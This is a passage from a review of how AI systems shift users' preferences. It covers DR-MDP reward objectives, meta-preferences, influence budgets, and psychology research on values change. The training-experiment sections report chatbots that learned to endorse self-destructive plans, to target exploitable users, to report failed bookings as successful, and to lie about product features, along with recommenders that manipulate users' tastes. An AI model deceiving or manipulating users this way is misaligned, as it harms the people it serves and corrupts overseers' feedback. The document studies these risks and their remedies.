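### Reward functions that change

Dean, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another*, model a user and an AI system as two coupled dynamical systems, in which each one's outputs change the other's internal state. In their example of a video service, a viewer's attention span at each step is half its previous value plus the quality of the latest video, and her watch time is quality multiplied by attention span. If quality stays at 1, her attention span and watch time both settle at 2. If the service then doubles the quality, a forecast that treats her attention span as fixed would give a watch time of 4, but watch time actually rises to 8 because better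 videos also lengthen her attention span.

A model like this predicts how a person will change, but it leaves open whether to judge the outcome by her old preferences or her new ones. Carroll and colleagues address that question with the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states of the world, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and one reward function to maximize. A DR-MDP has a whole family of reward functions:

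M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of world states, and A is the set of actions open to the AI system. Each θ in Θ is a cognitive state of the person, which includes her preferences, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects her evaluations. R_θ gives the value she places on each action when she is in state θ. The transition function T gives the joint probability of the next world state and cognitive state, so a single action can change both.

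The same evening can now have several values, and someone has to decide which of them to add up. Writing R(θ; a) for the value of action a to the person in state θ, three obvious totals over H steps are

real-time reward = Σ R(θ_t; a_t),

initial reward = Σ R(θ_0; a_t),

final reward = Σ R(θ_H; a_t).

Real-time reward uses the person's values at each moment, initial reward uses her values at the start, and final reward uses her values at the end. Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods implicitly choose among these. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks comes close to maximizing real-time reward, since each click reflects the user's state when she clicks. RLHF is more like final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have changed them. Learning a reward model once and then optimizing against it over long conversations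 resembles initial reward. These matches are approximate and rest on simplifying assumptions.

### The late-night user in numbers

Suppose that at first an evening of staying up with the chatbot is worth −2 to the late-night user, and an evening when it says goodnight at eleven is worth +1. After she stays up once, her preferences change permanently, so that staying up is worth +3 to her and an early goodnight is still worth +1. We can compare a chatbot that keeps her up every evening with one that always says goodnight at eleven.

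Over H evenings, keeping her up earns a real-time reward of −2 + 3(H − 1), or 3H − 5, and saying goodnight earns H. Saying goodnight earns more over two evenings (2 against 1), but keeping her up earns more over three or more (4 against 3 when H = 3).

Initial reward counts every late evening as −2, including the ones she has come to enjoy. Keeping her up totals −2H and not keeping her up totals H, so initial reward never favours keeping her up. Final reward applies the values she ends up with to the whole period. If the chatbot keeps her up, even the first evening, which she disliked at the time, counts as +3. The totals become 3H and H, so final reward favours keeping her up from H = 1.

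None of the totals includes a term for wellbeing. If the late nights were making her ill, but the illness didn't affect how she rated her evenings, every figure above would stay the same.

Maximizing initial reward can also lead to bad advice. Suppose the option worth −2 at first and +3 later is an evening out with friends, and the assistant can either encourage her to go or leave her at home, where an evening is always worth +1. After months alone, she finds the first outing awkward but then begins to look forward to later ones. The numbers are the same as before, but now maximizing real-time reward leads to the better advice, while maximizing initial reward would keep her at home indefinitely.

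### Influence and long horizons

To say that the chatbot influenced her, one has to say what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing. Her natural reward evolution is the distribution of paths that her cognitive state would follow under that policy:

P(θ_0, …, θ_{H−1} | π_noop).

A policy influences her if it produces a different distribution. An objective has an influence incentive if every optimal policy for it influences her. This definition includes side effects, so a system can meet it without containing a representation of her preferences or a plan to change them.

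If saying goodnight counts as inaction, the woman's natural evolution is to go on disliking late nights, and real-time reward has an influence incentive from the third evening. Theorem 1 of Carroll and colleagues generalizes the example. It applies to a finite DR-MDP with two reward functions and no randomness, in which the person cannot go back once the system has influenced her. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the long run. If some policy satisfies

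r̄(after influence) − max r̄(without influence) > ε

for a positive ε, then over a long enough horizon real-time reward has an influence incentive.

This is because changing her lowers the reward only once but raises it at every later step. For the late-night user the two averages are 3 and 1, so every additional evening adds 2 to the advantage of keeping her up. A larger initial loss would only delay the point at which influence yields more total reward. If her first late evening were worth −20 instead of −2, keeping her up would still yield the higher total real-time reward from the twelfth evening.

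A short horizon rules out some strategies. A system that plans one step ahead would say goodnight to this user on the first evening. But Carroll and colleagues use a clickbait example to show that short horizons have dangers of their own. Clickbait earns a higher reward at once but leaves the user disillusioned with the service, which lowers later rewards. A system that plans only one step ahead shows clickbait, while one that plans further ahead shows ordinary news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. However, a longer horizon also lets a system use slower strategies, such as getting the user into a habit.

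### A conspiracy theorist and a poet

In another of their cases, Bob would hate to become a conspiracy theorist. He values inaction by a recommender at 10 and conspiracy content at −100. Seeing such content turns him into a believer, who values it at 100 and inaction at −100. Over two steps, showing him the content gives a total real-time reward of 0, and inaction gives 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, so the recommender maximizes this reward by converting him.

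Carroll and colleagues then give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges while she is tired, but she does once she is energized. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana. Since the two cases have the same mathematical structure, no formula that uses only that structure can give both answers. To get both, the designer has to add something else, such as a judgment that exercise is good for Diana or that Bob's new beliefs are false.

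The poet case, adapted from Parfit, is a problem for initial reward. Derek's greatest ambition is to write poetry, even though it wouldn't make him happy. His AI assistant could motivate him to begin, but once he lives as a poet he dislikes it and values each further step at −10. Initial reward counts only the values he had when he was ambitious, so it favours encouraging him forever. This gives the assistant a reason to change his preferences, which initial reward was supposed to remove.

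Optimizing for people's initial reward functions can also keep their preferences from changing. If Bob already believed in conspiracies when the developers learned his reward function, the best policy under that function would be to keep him believing, and to restore his belief if he began to doubt. Periodically retraining the reward model might not help, since Bob would keep saying he wanted more of the same.

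Another defect of real-time reward is that it can favour influencing a person who objects throughout, because it treats numbers she gives in different states as amounts on one scale. Suppose she values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in her ordinary state, and inaction at 25 and influence at 20 once influenced. In both states she would rather the system did nothing. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, but influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, so real-time reward favours influence. Philosophers and economists dispute whether comparing numbers across states makes sense. Carroll and colleagues would respect the preference for inaction that she has in both states.

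### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. The table applies each of them to the late-night user, again with goodnight as inaction.

| Objective | What it maximizes | Main difficulty | Late-night user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by her values at that step | Changing her can pay | Up from H = 3 |
| Final reward | All steps by her values at the end | Her earlier objections don't count | Up from H = 1 |
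| Initial reward | All steps by her values at the start | Lock-in, and the poet case | Goodnight |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the values she would have had under inaction | No improvement on her natural path | Goodnight |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, provided her values evolve as under inaction | Rules out good influence too | Goodnight |
| Myopic reward | The next step only | Clickbait | Goodnight, unless she already likes staying up |
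| Privileged reward | All steps by one chosen set of values | Someone has to choose the values | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Policies that beat inaction by all the values she could come to have | Often allows only inaction | Goodnight |

Privileged reward is the formal version of appealing to informed preferences, and Carroll and colleagues cite coherent extrapolated volition as an example. The objective is only as good as the values someone picks for it. Even good values do not rule out unwelcome influence. If Derek's ambition were the privileged set of values, the assistant would still turn him into an unhappy poet.

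ParetoUD is one of the two objectives that Carroll and colleagues introduce themselves, and it tries to avoid that choice. The last two letters stand for "unambiguous desirability". A policy π has this property if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ is the expected total reward by the values of cognitive state θ. In other words, the policy must do at least as well as inaction by the standards of every state she could reach. ParetoUD then selects a policy from this group that no other member improves on for one state without doing worse for another. It can permit influence, which matters for tutoring and therapy, where influence is the purpose of the service.

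But a policy fails if it does worse than inaction by the values held in any one state. If the chatbot keeps the woman up on k evenings out of H, the total by her initial values is H − 3k. That is less than the H from inaction whenever k is above zero, so only saying goodnight every evening passes. In the version with friends, the same calculation rules out encouraging her to go out even once. Carroll and colleagues say that if only inaction passes, designers may need to ask whether they should build the system at all. Kanwal and Tran object that the criterion would often lead to inaction in real situations.

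This severity comes partly from how the example assigns values. If the woman realized at the start that she would soon enjoy the outings, she might already value the first one for that reason, and the veto would disappear. The result depends heavily on whether developers ask her to rate a single evening or the life it might lead to.

Inaction is also hard to define for a chatbot that someone has just spoken to. In the clickbait case, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction and acknowledge that this is somewhat arbitrary. They also assume throughout that the system knows all of a person's possible reward functions and how she moves between them. Developers would have to estimate both, perhaps by studying many people in different states and assuming that they change in similar ways. The objectives would conflict even if those estimates were perfect.

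### Preferences about preference change

A DR-MDP represents what people think of events directly, but their opinions about being changed only indirectly. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, propose learning those opinions too. A meta-preference is a preference about another preference. For example, someone may enjoy a film but wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and dislike that about herself.

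Ashton and Franklin distinguish meta-preferences about present tastes from wishes about future ones, because someone can have a guilty pleasure without wishing to lose it. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their preferences change. They generally welcome changes they make themselves through knowledge and experience, but not changes that someone else engineers without their permission.

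Ashton and Franklin use these distinctions to criticize earlier proposals to penalize a recommender for moving users' preferences away from their natural path. Some users welcome the change, and a causal analysis of what produced it cannot identify which ones. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender warn users before showing them something likely to change their tastes, as film classifications warn viewers about content. The recommender could also tell a user what it has inferred about her, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let her reject the inference. Similarly, the chatbot could ask the late-night user one afternoon whether she would mind starting to look forward to staying up.

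Suppose she says that she would mind, and the developers subtract a one-off penalty m from real-time reward if she comes to prefer late nights. Keeping her up then earns 3H − 5 − m, compared with H for saying goodnight, so it earns more whenever H is greater than (5 + m)/2. With m = 10, that means any horizon of eight evenings or more. However large the penalty, keeping her up earns more over a long enough horizon. To remove the incentive, the developers would have to subtract at least 2 for every evening that the unwanted preference lasts, or forbid the change outright.

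To ask for consent, the system must also predict how an item will change a particular person, which is hard. Meta-preferences raise the identification problem again, because a user who says "I wish I went to bed earlier" may be expressing a settled view or may just be saying what she thinks a sensible person says.

Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences. A fast-food restaurant can change what someone wants to eat now without changing her wish to be healthy, though a chronic illness might change even that. They concede that a recommender could target the meta-preferences first. A chatbot that persuaded the late-night user that sleep is overrated could then get her sincere consent to everything that followed. They say further research is needed on how easily a system could do this.

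### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran propose to cap the total amount of change. Let π be the system's policy and π_0 a baseline policy for comparison. The gap between the person's expected preferences under the two policies at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π0[θ_t]),

where d is some measure of distance. A policy is admissible only if

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

B is the influence budget for the whole period. The second condition is meant to prevent sudden shifts.

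Suppose the developers track the value that the late-night user puts on staying up. During one evening it rises from −2 to +3, a change of 5, so any δ_max below 5 rules it out. If δ_max is 5 or more and the budget B is 20, each evening the new preference persists uses up 5, and the budget runs out after four evenings.

A change therefore uses more of the budget the longer it lasts. This is useful against a craving, but it equally restricts healthier shifts, which also have to last. The distance measure also ignores direction, so learning to enjoy evenings with friends counts as much as learning to enjoy late nights with a chatbot. Because the method compares averages, it could also miss large changes. If a policy were equally likely to push someone a long way in either of two opposite directions, her expected preferences might not move at all.

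A suitable baseline could ease some of these problems. For an educational system, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the student's preferences with those she would develop under a human tutor, so that the budget covers only departures from ordinary teaching. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention works badly when a person's path already includes harm such as addiction, because helping her counts as influence. For the late-night user, the baseline could be the influence of a sensible friend, though the developers would have to decide what such a friend would tell her.

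The budget is one of five constraints in Kanwal and Tran's framework. The others concern conflict between a person's layers of preference, her verdict at the end, factual errors that shape what she wants, and how far the system keeps her options open when it is uncertain about her. Kanwal and Tran leave the distance measures and numerical limits as open questions, so nobody can yet calculate whether a given chatbot stays within those limits.

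Unlike the eight objectives, the framework includes wellbeing. Within the constraints, the system should maximize R*, the person's true wellbeing over the whole period, which covers objective flourishing and the satisfaction of her preferences. Nobody can observe R* directly, so the system must estimate it from her behaviour, feedback and language. For the late-night user, that estimate again depends on whether her 8 late nights out of 10 show that she values them or that she gives in.

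## Training experiments with simulated users and delayed feedback

Even if a system has a theoretical incentive to influence users, ordinary training may not teach it to do so. Researchers can test this by training a system and observing its behavior. Most of these experiments use simulated users, because researchers can read the users' preferences exactly and a harmful system hurts no real people.

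### Recommenders that move preferences

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates users whose tastes change in response to what a recommender shows them. At each step, a user picks an item from a list, usually one that suits her. Her tastes then drift toward ones that are easier to satisfy with the items she expects to see. Users with certain tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement by shifting users toward those tastes.

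One recommender maximized engagement at the next step only, and another used reinforcement learning to maximize it over the long run. The long-run recommender shifted users' tastes far from where they started and into one region. The next-step recommender had the same effect, but more weakly.

Carroll and colleagues then scored the items users chose against three sets of preferences: the users' preferences at the time, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They also trained versions of both recommenders to maximize the sum of the three scores, which penalizes moving users away from the last two sets of preferences.

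| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but the items it recommended had slightly negative value by users' initial preferences. Adding the penalty made that value positive and reduced engagement by about 30 percent. The penalized system's higher total is partly to be expected, because it was trained to maximize that total.

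A real platform cannot observe its users' preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a neural network to infer them from past choices. A penalized long-run recommender trained only on this learned model did almost as well, with a true total of 15.52 against 16.05. The learned model was less accurate at evaluating bad recommenders. It estimated the unpenalized recommender's total at 7.17, when the true figure was 3.36, but still ranked it below the penalized one.

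The researchers chose a setting that rewards shifting users' preferences, and they note that some real settings do not. The penalty also treats preference change under random recommendations as natural, and it is open to Ashton and Franklin's objection that some users welcome a change in their tastes.

Preferences can narrow even when a recommender does not plan for the long term. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a contextual bandit, a type of algorithm that news and music services use. It mostly recommends what it currently rates highest (exploitation) and sometimes tries something else (exploration). The algorithm is designed for fixed tastes, but in the model each recommendation shifts the user's tastes toward the recommended item. They replace this random sequence of recommendations and taste changes with a differential equation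 that describes its average long-run behaviour.

Under certain conditions, the algorithm still learns what the population prefers, despite its false assumption. But algorithms that exploit more can polarize users and leave them preferring a narrower set of items. A system can therefore narrow users' tastes and still estimate them accurately. This narrowing may not be bad for users. Lankireddy and colleagues cite a study of film recommendations in which the suggestions narrowed over time, and the people who followed them had a positive experience.

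### Training chatbots on approval

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. Other language models played the users, who talked about personal problems, asked for help with a booking or advice on a risky choice, or raised political questions.

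When every user rewarded harmful replies, the chatbot learned to give them within a few rounds of training. It encouraged self-destructive plans, agreed with extreme opinions, and reported failed bookings as successful. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

The researchers then made only some of the users in the personal-problems setting "gameable", meaning that they would reward a harmful reply. With a share of just 2 percent, the chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background descriptions and treated them badly, while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. A simple formula suggests why the share matters so little. If R₁ is the average reward from ordinary users and R₂ the average from gameable ones, the chatbot's overall reward is

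0.98 R₁ + 0.02 R₂.

A chatbot that can tell the groups apart can raise R₂ without lowering R₁. Shrinking the second group weakens the training signal but does not change which behaviour scores best.

The remedies gave mixed results:

- Mixing in standard safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the personal-problems setting, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on safety tests.
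- Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of making them.
- Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no deterioration. With 2 percent gameable users, the trained model scored the same as the original.

Williams and colleagues also had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying. The reasoning almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Such text may not reflect how a model produces its answer, but this result is a reason not to treat an assistant's stated concern for wellbeing as evidence that its advice is good.

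Most of these simulated users already wanted what the chatbot encouraged, so the experiment mainly shows a system exploiting existing desires. The setting about risky choices comes closest to preference change, because users began undecided and the trained chatbot made them much more likely to take the risk. The researchers acknowledge that this setup is unrealistic, since users who took the risk always had a good experience.

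Companies can run a version of this experiment on real people. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's assistant partly on the heart emoji, which users attach to about one message in a thousand. The researchers fitted a reward model to a million examples, combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the assistant. The version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 percent more of them than the version that gave them no weight, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 percent.

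The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. It also said "bye" in 2.8 percent of its replies, up from 0.72 percent, because users tend to give hearts at the end of a conversation. This flaw might by chance have sent the late-night user to bed earlier, though hearts don't measure her sleep. Minutes of chat don't either, and an assistant trained on them would have learned to prolong the conversation.

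Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using the assistant a week later. The late-night user would also score highly on this measure of retention. The experiment did not measure wellbeing, and it cannot show whether users' preferences changed, since a more cheerful assistant could get more hearts from people whose tastes stayed the same.

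More recently, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, trained versions of a small Llama model on considered ratings that people from many countries gave in 2023. Two years later, 530 of the same people talked with these models and the original, without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.33 points higher than the original, and the one tailored to them 5.78 points higher. Most of the personalized model's improvement therefore came from learning what people in general like.

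Training on the ratings also increased the models' sycophancy by 0.50 points on a ten-point scale and their tendency to act like a friend by 0.63. Participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of either trait, though specific, tailored content was more strongly associated with high ratings. These shifts are far milder than the behaviour in the simulations, but they come from real people's ratings rather than from simulated users designed to be exploitable.

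### Rating advice after its consequences

Part of the trouble is that someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess how it will turn out, and the assistant can influence her guess. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a remedy called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (*RLHS*), in which a model simulates what happens next and the rater sees the simulated outcome before judging.

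In the main setting, a chatbot advises a shopper who needs a product with a certain feature. Her true utility is 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a product without the feature. If she buys one with the feature, her utility is the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid, so the cheapest suitable product gives a utility of 1.

Suppose she needs a television with 8K resolution and the shop has none. The chatbot says that the cheapest model has it, and she is 90 percent sure this is true. At the end of the conversation, her expected utility is

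0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8.

An honest answer would have left the customer with nothing to buy and a utility of 0, so the lie gets the higher rating if she rates the chatbot immediately. Once she has seen the television, the lie has a utility of −1, and the honest answer rates higher. A world model determines the outcome independently of what the chatbot told her, so the chatbot gains nothing by raising her hopes.

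During training with simulated raters, satisfaction rose under both immediate and hindsight feedback. True utility rose under hindsight feedback but fell below zero under immediate feedback. Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with help from the two trained chatbots.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
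| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most instructive because a developer who collected only those ratings would have seen almost no difference between the chatbots. These results are some of the best evidence that changing the feedback can make an assistant better for real people, at least in a small task.

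The task is easy in one respect, because the researchers told participants what they needed, and learning the outcome did not change those needs. Hindsight therefore corrected their information without changing their standard. Simulating the next morning might help the late-night user in the same way, by reminding her how tired she will be. Simulating the next year is more difficult, because by then she may have stopped missing her friends and might rate the late nights highly. Hindsight feedback would then have the same weakness as final reward, which evaluates everything by the values a person ends up with.

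### A value or the style that came with it

An AI system still has to interpret better-timed feedback. Suppose the late-night user keeps choosing replies that encourage her to call a friend, and these replies are also short and informal. She may value the encouragement or the style. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025), presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, tested whether language models infer the underlying value or the stylistic preference from choices like these.

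In one experiment, each model was given between 5 and 40 choices by one user, who always preferred options that combined a particular value with a particular surface feature, such as avoiding harm with formal language. The model then had to predict the user's choice when the pairing was reversed, so that one option had the value and the other had the surface feature. Across nine models, the predictions matched the value only 30 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. More examples made no difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to go by the underlying value raised the figure to only 33 percent.

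The examples fit both explanations equally well, so a model's answer shows its prior assumption. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always the reasonable choice, and that examples in which value and style always occur together are a worst case. But the result is some evidence against the hope that language models bring good priors about human values to the task. The models did well when the researchers told them which value each option expressed, which suggests that they understood the values but did not infer them from someone's choices.

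The nine models, which include GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from April 2025 or earlier, so the average describes older models. The researchers also put the examples in the prompt instead of training the models on them, so a system trained on millions of choices might behave differently.

### Assistants that hold people to their past values

Even a correct estimate of a user's values can become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* simulates 1,000 people, each with a personal assistant, while the values that would suit their circumstances slowly change. People learn from their surroundings at rate w. Each assistant updates its estimate of its user's values at rate λ and pulls the user toward that estimate with strength α. The paper calls α "alignment strength", though it measures the assistant's influence on the user.

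For one user and a steady change of v per step, her values settle at a fixed distance behind her circumstances:

lag = v (α + λ) / (λ w).

With w = 0.05 and no pull from an assistant, she is 20 steps behind. With the paper's default values of 0.1 for both α and λ, she is 40 steps behind, and raising α to 0.5 makes it 120. If the assistant also learns faster, with λ at 0.5, the lag returns to 40 steps.

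The distance between the assistant's estimate and the user's actual values is v/λ, which does not depend on α. An assistant that holds its user back three times as far therefore looks just as accurate. In the simulations, when circumstances changed suddenly, people whose assistants pulled strongly on them got stuck far from the values that now suited them. They kept using the assistants, which still agreed with them.

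In the basic model, the assistants do not make people alike. When circumstances are stable, the assistants' influence disappears in the long run, and groups merge only if people influence one another strongly. The assistants do push people toward uniformity in an extension where developers give every assistant the same set of values.

The proposed remedy is for an assistant to weaken its influence and learn faster when its user falls behind. That requires knowing which values suit her circumstances, which nobody can simply look up. The simulation also counts adapting to one's surroundings as success. If everyone the late-night user knew began staying up with chatbots, her attachment to an early bedtime could count as a failure to adapt. The paper acknowledges that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

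### What simulated users leave out

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, each participant's profile and had it repeat the experiment in that person's place. As a group, the simulated users ranked the four models in the same order as the real users. But they picked the same favourite as the person they were simulating only 32 percent of the time, when chance would give 25 percent. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time.

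When real people talked with the models, flattery from either side predicted more flattery from the other at the next turn, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so. An experiment with simulated users like these could miss the mutual escalation that makes sycophancy worrying.

Newer models simulate users better in some respects. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) compared real users' replies with simulated ones in conversations where an assistant had challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Real users objected after 20.5 percent of challenges and 8.2 percent of endorsements, while a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna objected after 27.1 percent of each. The simulator responded mainly to whether the assistant was right, and sometimes disputed the opinion it was supposed to hold.

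Claude Opus 5.5 came closer to the human pattern, objecting after 43.4 percent of challenges and 23.6 percent of endorsements, though it still objected far too often. A simulated user who corrects flattering falsehoods gives an assistant less reason to produce them than a real person might, so an experiment with such users could understate the risk of training on approval. An experiment with users as exploitable as those of Williams and colleagues could overstate it.

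Even a simulator that matched people's replies perfectly would not show whether people change. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), for example, uses a frozen language model to simulate users, so they cannot change during the experiment as the assistant does. Some of them also have instructions to give only positive feedback and to accept refusals without objection. When simulated preferences do change, as in the recommender experiments, they follow a rule the researchers wrote. Such experiments can show what a system would do if people changed in that way.

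The same is true of wellbeing, because a simulated user's report of a bad night's sleep is only a prediction of what someone might say. These experiments define utility as engagement, a price ratio, or closeness to a set of values that the researchers specified. *PRISM-X* offers some evidence from real participants on whether preferences change. Between 2023 and 2025, the share who used language models daily rose from 5 to 32 percent, yet 92 percent agreed that what they had written in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. They could see their old statements when they answered, which may have encouraged agreement, and the statements were about chatbots, not what they wanted from their own lives.

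## Studies of values clarification between people

Since the 1950s, psychologists have studied how people's values change in therapy, classrooms and laboratories. Some used values clarification, in which structured questions or exercises help people work out what matters to them without telling them what should. Others promoted a particular value. Studies that promote a value can show that values change, but only values clarification can show whether people move toward wellbeing without being pushed.

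### Rogers and the valuing process

Carl Rogers thought that people's preferences do move toward wellbeing in the right conditions. Rogers (1964), in *Toward a Modern Approach to Values*, begins with infants, who welcome milk when hungry and spit it out when full. He infers that people are born with an "organismic valuing process", a way of judging each experience by whether it helps them live and develop. Children then discover that love depends on approval and adopt other people's judgments as their own. In one of his examples, a boy senses that his parents prize him more when he thinks of becoming a doctor. He comes to want this above everything, and at college he can't understand why he keeps failing chemistry. He realizes only in counselling that he dislikes the subject and doesn't want the career.

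According to Rogers, a relationship can restore the process if another person values the client as she is, understands her feelings and lets her have them without fear. She can then notice when a choice turns out badly and correct it. This resembles Railton's wants/interests mechanism, but Rogers adds that people fail to learn from experience because they are afraid of losing approval.

Rogers goes further and claims that as people become more open to their experience, they come to value similar things, and that these things are good for them, for the people around them and for the survival of the species. He reports that his clients moved away from pretence, from a sense of what they "ought" to be and from pleasing others for its own sake. They moved toward directing their own lives, accepting their feelings and having close relationships. He says he saw the same changes in the clients of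 very different therapists, and in the United States, the Netherlands, France and Japan. He calls his propositions "decidedly tentative hypotheses".

Rogers's evidence is mostly his own experience as a therapist. The directions he lists also resemble what his kind of therapy encourages, so a client whose therapist values openness to feeling may learn to value it too. Rogers raises this worry near the start of the essay and answers it mainly with his observation that the therapist's personality made no difference.

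The hypothesis is also hard to refute. Maurer and Daukantaitė (2020) defend it in *Revisiting the Organismic Valuing Process Theory of Personal Growth*. Following Rogers, they attribute habits that harm a person to "conditions of worth", the demands she must meet before others accept her. They cite some support for this, including a study in which adolescents hid their true selves to win approval when their parents' support was conditional. But if every harmful preference counts as a sign of bad conditions, no preference could count against the theory. A fair test has to specify the conditions beforehand and then measure which way people move.

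For *In Search of the Organismic Valuing Process* (2003), Sheldon, Arndt and Houser-Marko ran three studies in which they asked people to rate a set of goals and later to rate them again. Some goals were intrinsic, such as close relationships and personal growth, and others were extrinsic, such as wealth and popularity. On average, the ratings shifted toward the intrinsic goals, which would not be expected if people changed their minds at random.

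Social desirability is a rival explanation, since wanting close friends sounds better than wanting fame. It could explain the shift only if the wish to look good grew between the two ratings, perhaps because people had worked out what the questionnaire was about. A constant wish would raise intrinsic ratings equally on both occasions. The design also leaves out the accepting relationship that Rogers considered so important. At most, the study shows that people drift toward intrinsic goals when they reconsider their goals, and it measured changes in ratings, not in how people lived.

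People's wishes about their own character fit half of Rogers's prediction. In the two studies of *Which positive personality traits do people want to change?* (2023), the more closely a character strength was tied to wellbeing, the more people wanted to change their level of it, though the relationship was modest (standardized coefficients of 0.23 and 0.11). The more closely a strength was tied to morality, the less they wanted to change it (−0.14 and −0.09). This suggests that people's wishes for themselves follow their own wellbeing more closely than the good of others, though Rogers expected the two to go together.

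### Which values go with wellbeing

A drift toward intrinsic goals is an improvement only if those goals are better for people. According to self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, they are better because they satisfy people's needs for autonomy, competence and good relationships more directly than money or status does. Maurer and Daukantaitė cite studies in which people with mainly intrinsic aspirations reported higher wellbeing and less depression and anxiety.

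The largest body of evidence concerns materialism, the priority people give to money and possessions. Across 175 studies, more materialistic people tended to report lower wellbeing. The average correlation on the most widely used questionnaires is about −0.19. Materialism therefore accounts for less than 4 percent of the differences in wellbeing between people (the square of the correlation), so it is a poor predictor of any one person's wellbeing.

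Studies that use broader lists of values have less consistent results. Most recent experiments use the theory of psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who arranges ten values in a circle. Neighbouring values share a motive, and opposite ones conflict. Self-transcendence values, which cover concern for other people and for nature, are opposite self-enhancement values, which cover power and achievement. Openness to change is opposite conservation, which covers security, conformity and tradition.

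Some researchers call self-direction, achievement, benevolence and universalism "healthy" values, and security, conformity, power and tradition "unhealthy" ones. *A within-study cross-validation of the values-as-ideals measure* (2022) notes that researchers use this division even though the results behind it have not replicated. Achievement counts as healthy because it involves competence, but Schwartz defines it as success by social standards, which sounds much like an extrinsic goal.

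Following the same people over time gives better evidence than comparing different people. After Iceland's banks collapsed in 2008, 515 adults there answered questions about materialism and wellbeing twice, six months apart. On average, they became slightly more materialistic. Wellbeing rose among those who became less materialistic and fell among those who became more so. Studies of young Americans over two years and twelve years showed the same pattern. In Iceland, a change in materialism predicted wellbeing with a coefficient of −0.30, but a change in wellbeing also predicted materialism, with a coefficient of −0.24. This means people may care less about money because they feel better.

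A randomized trial in the American Midwest tried to separate the two by changing materialism directly. Families recruited mainly through churches joined either a financial education programme or a comparison group that received only occasional emails. In the programme, a parent and adolescent attended three three-hour sessions. They discussed advertising, the difference between needs and wants, and how to divide money between sharing, saving and spending. They also kept a diary of advertisements they saw. The researchers measured materialism partly by asking the adolescents how much of an imaginary $100 gift they would spend on things they wanted.

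The analysis covered 71 adolescents aged 10 to 17. Over a year, materialism fell slightly in the programme group and rose slightly in the comparison group, though the difference was no longer statistically clear once the researchers controlled for age. The programme had no detectable effect on life satisfaction or anxiety. Self-esteem changed only among adolescents who had been highly materialistic at the start, rising in the programme group and falling in the comparison group.

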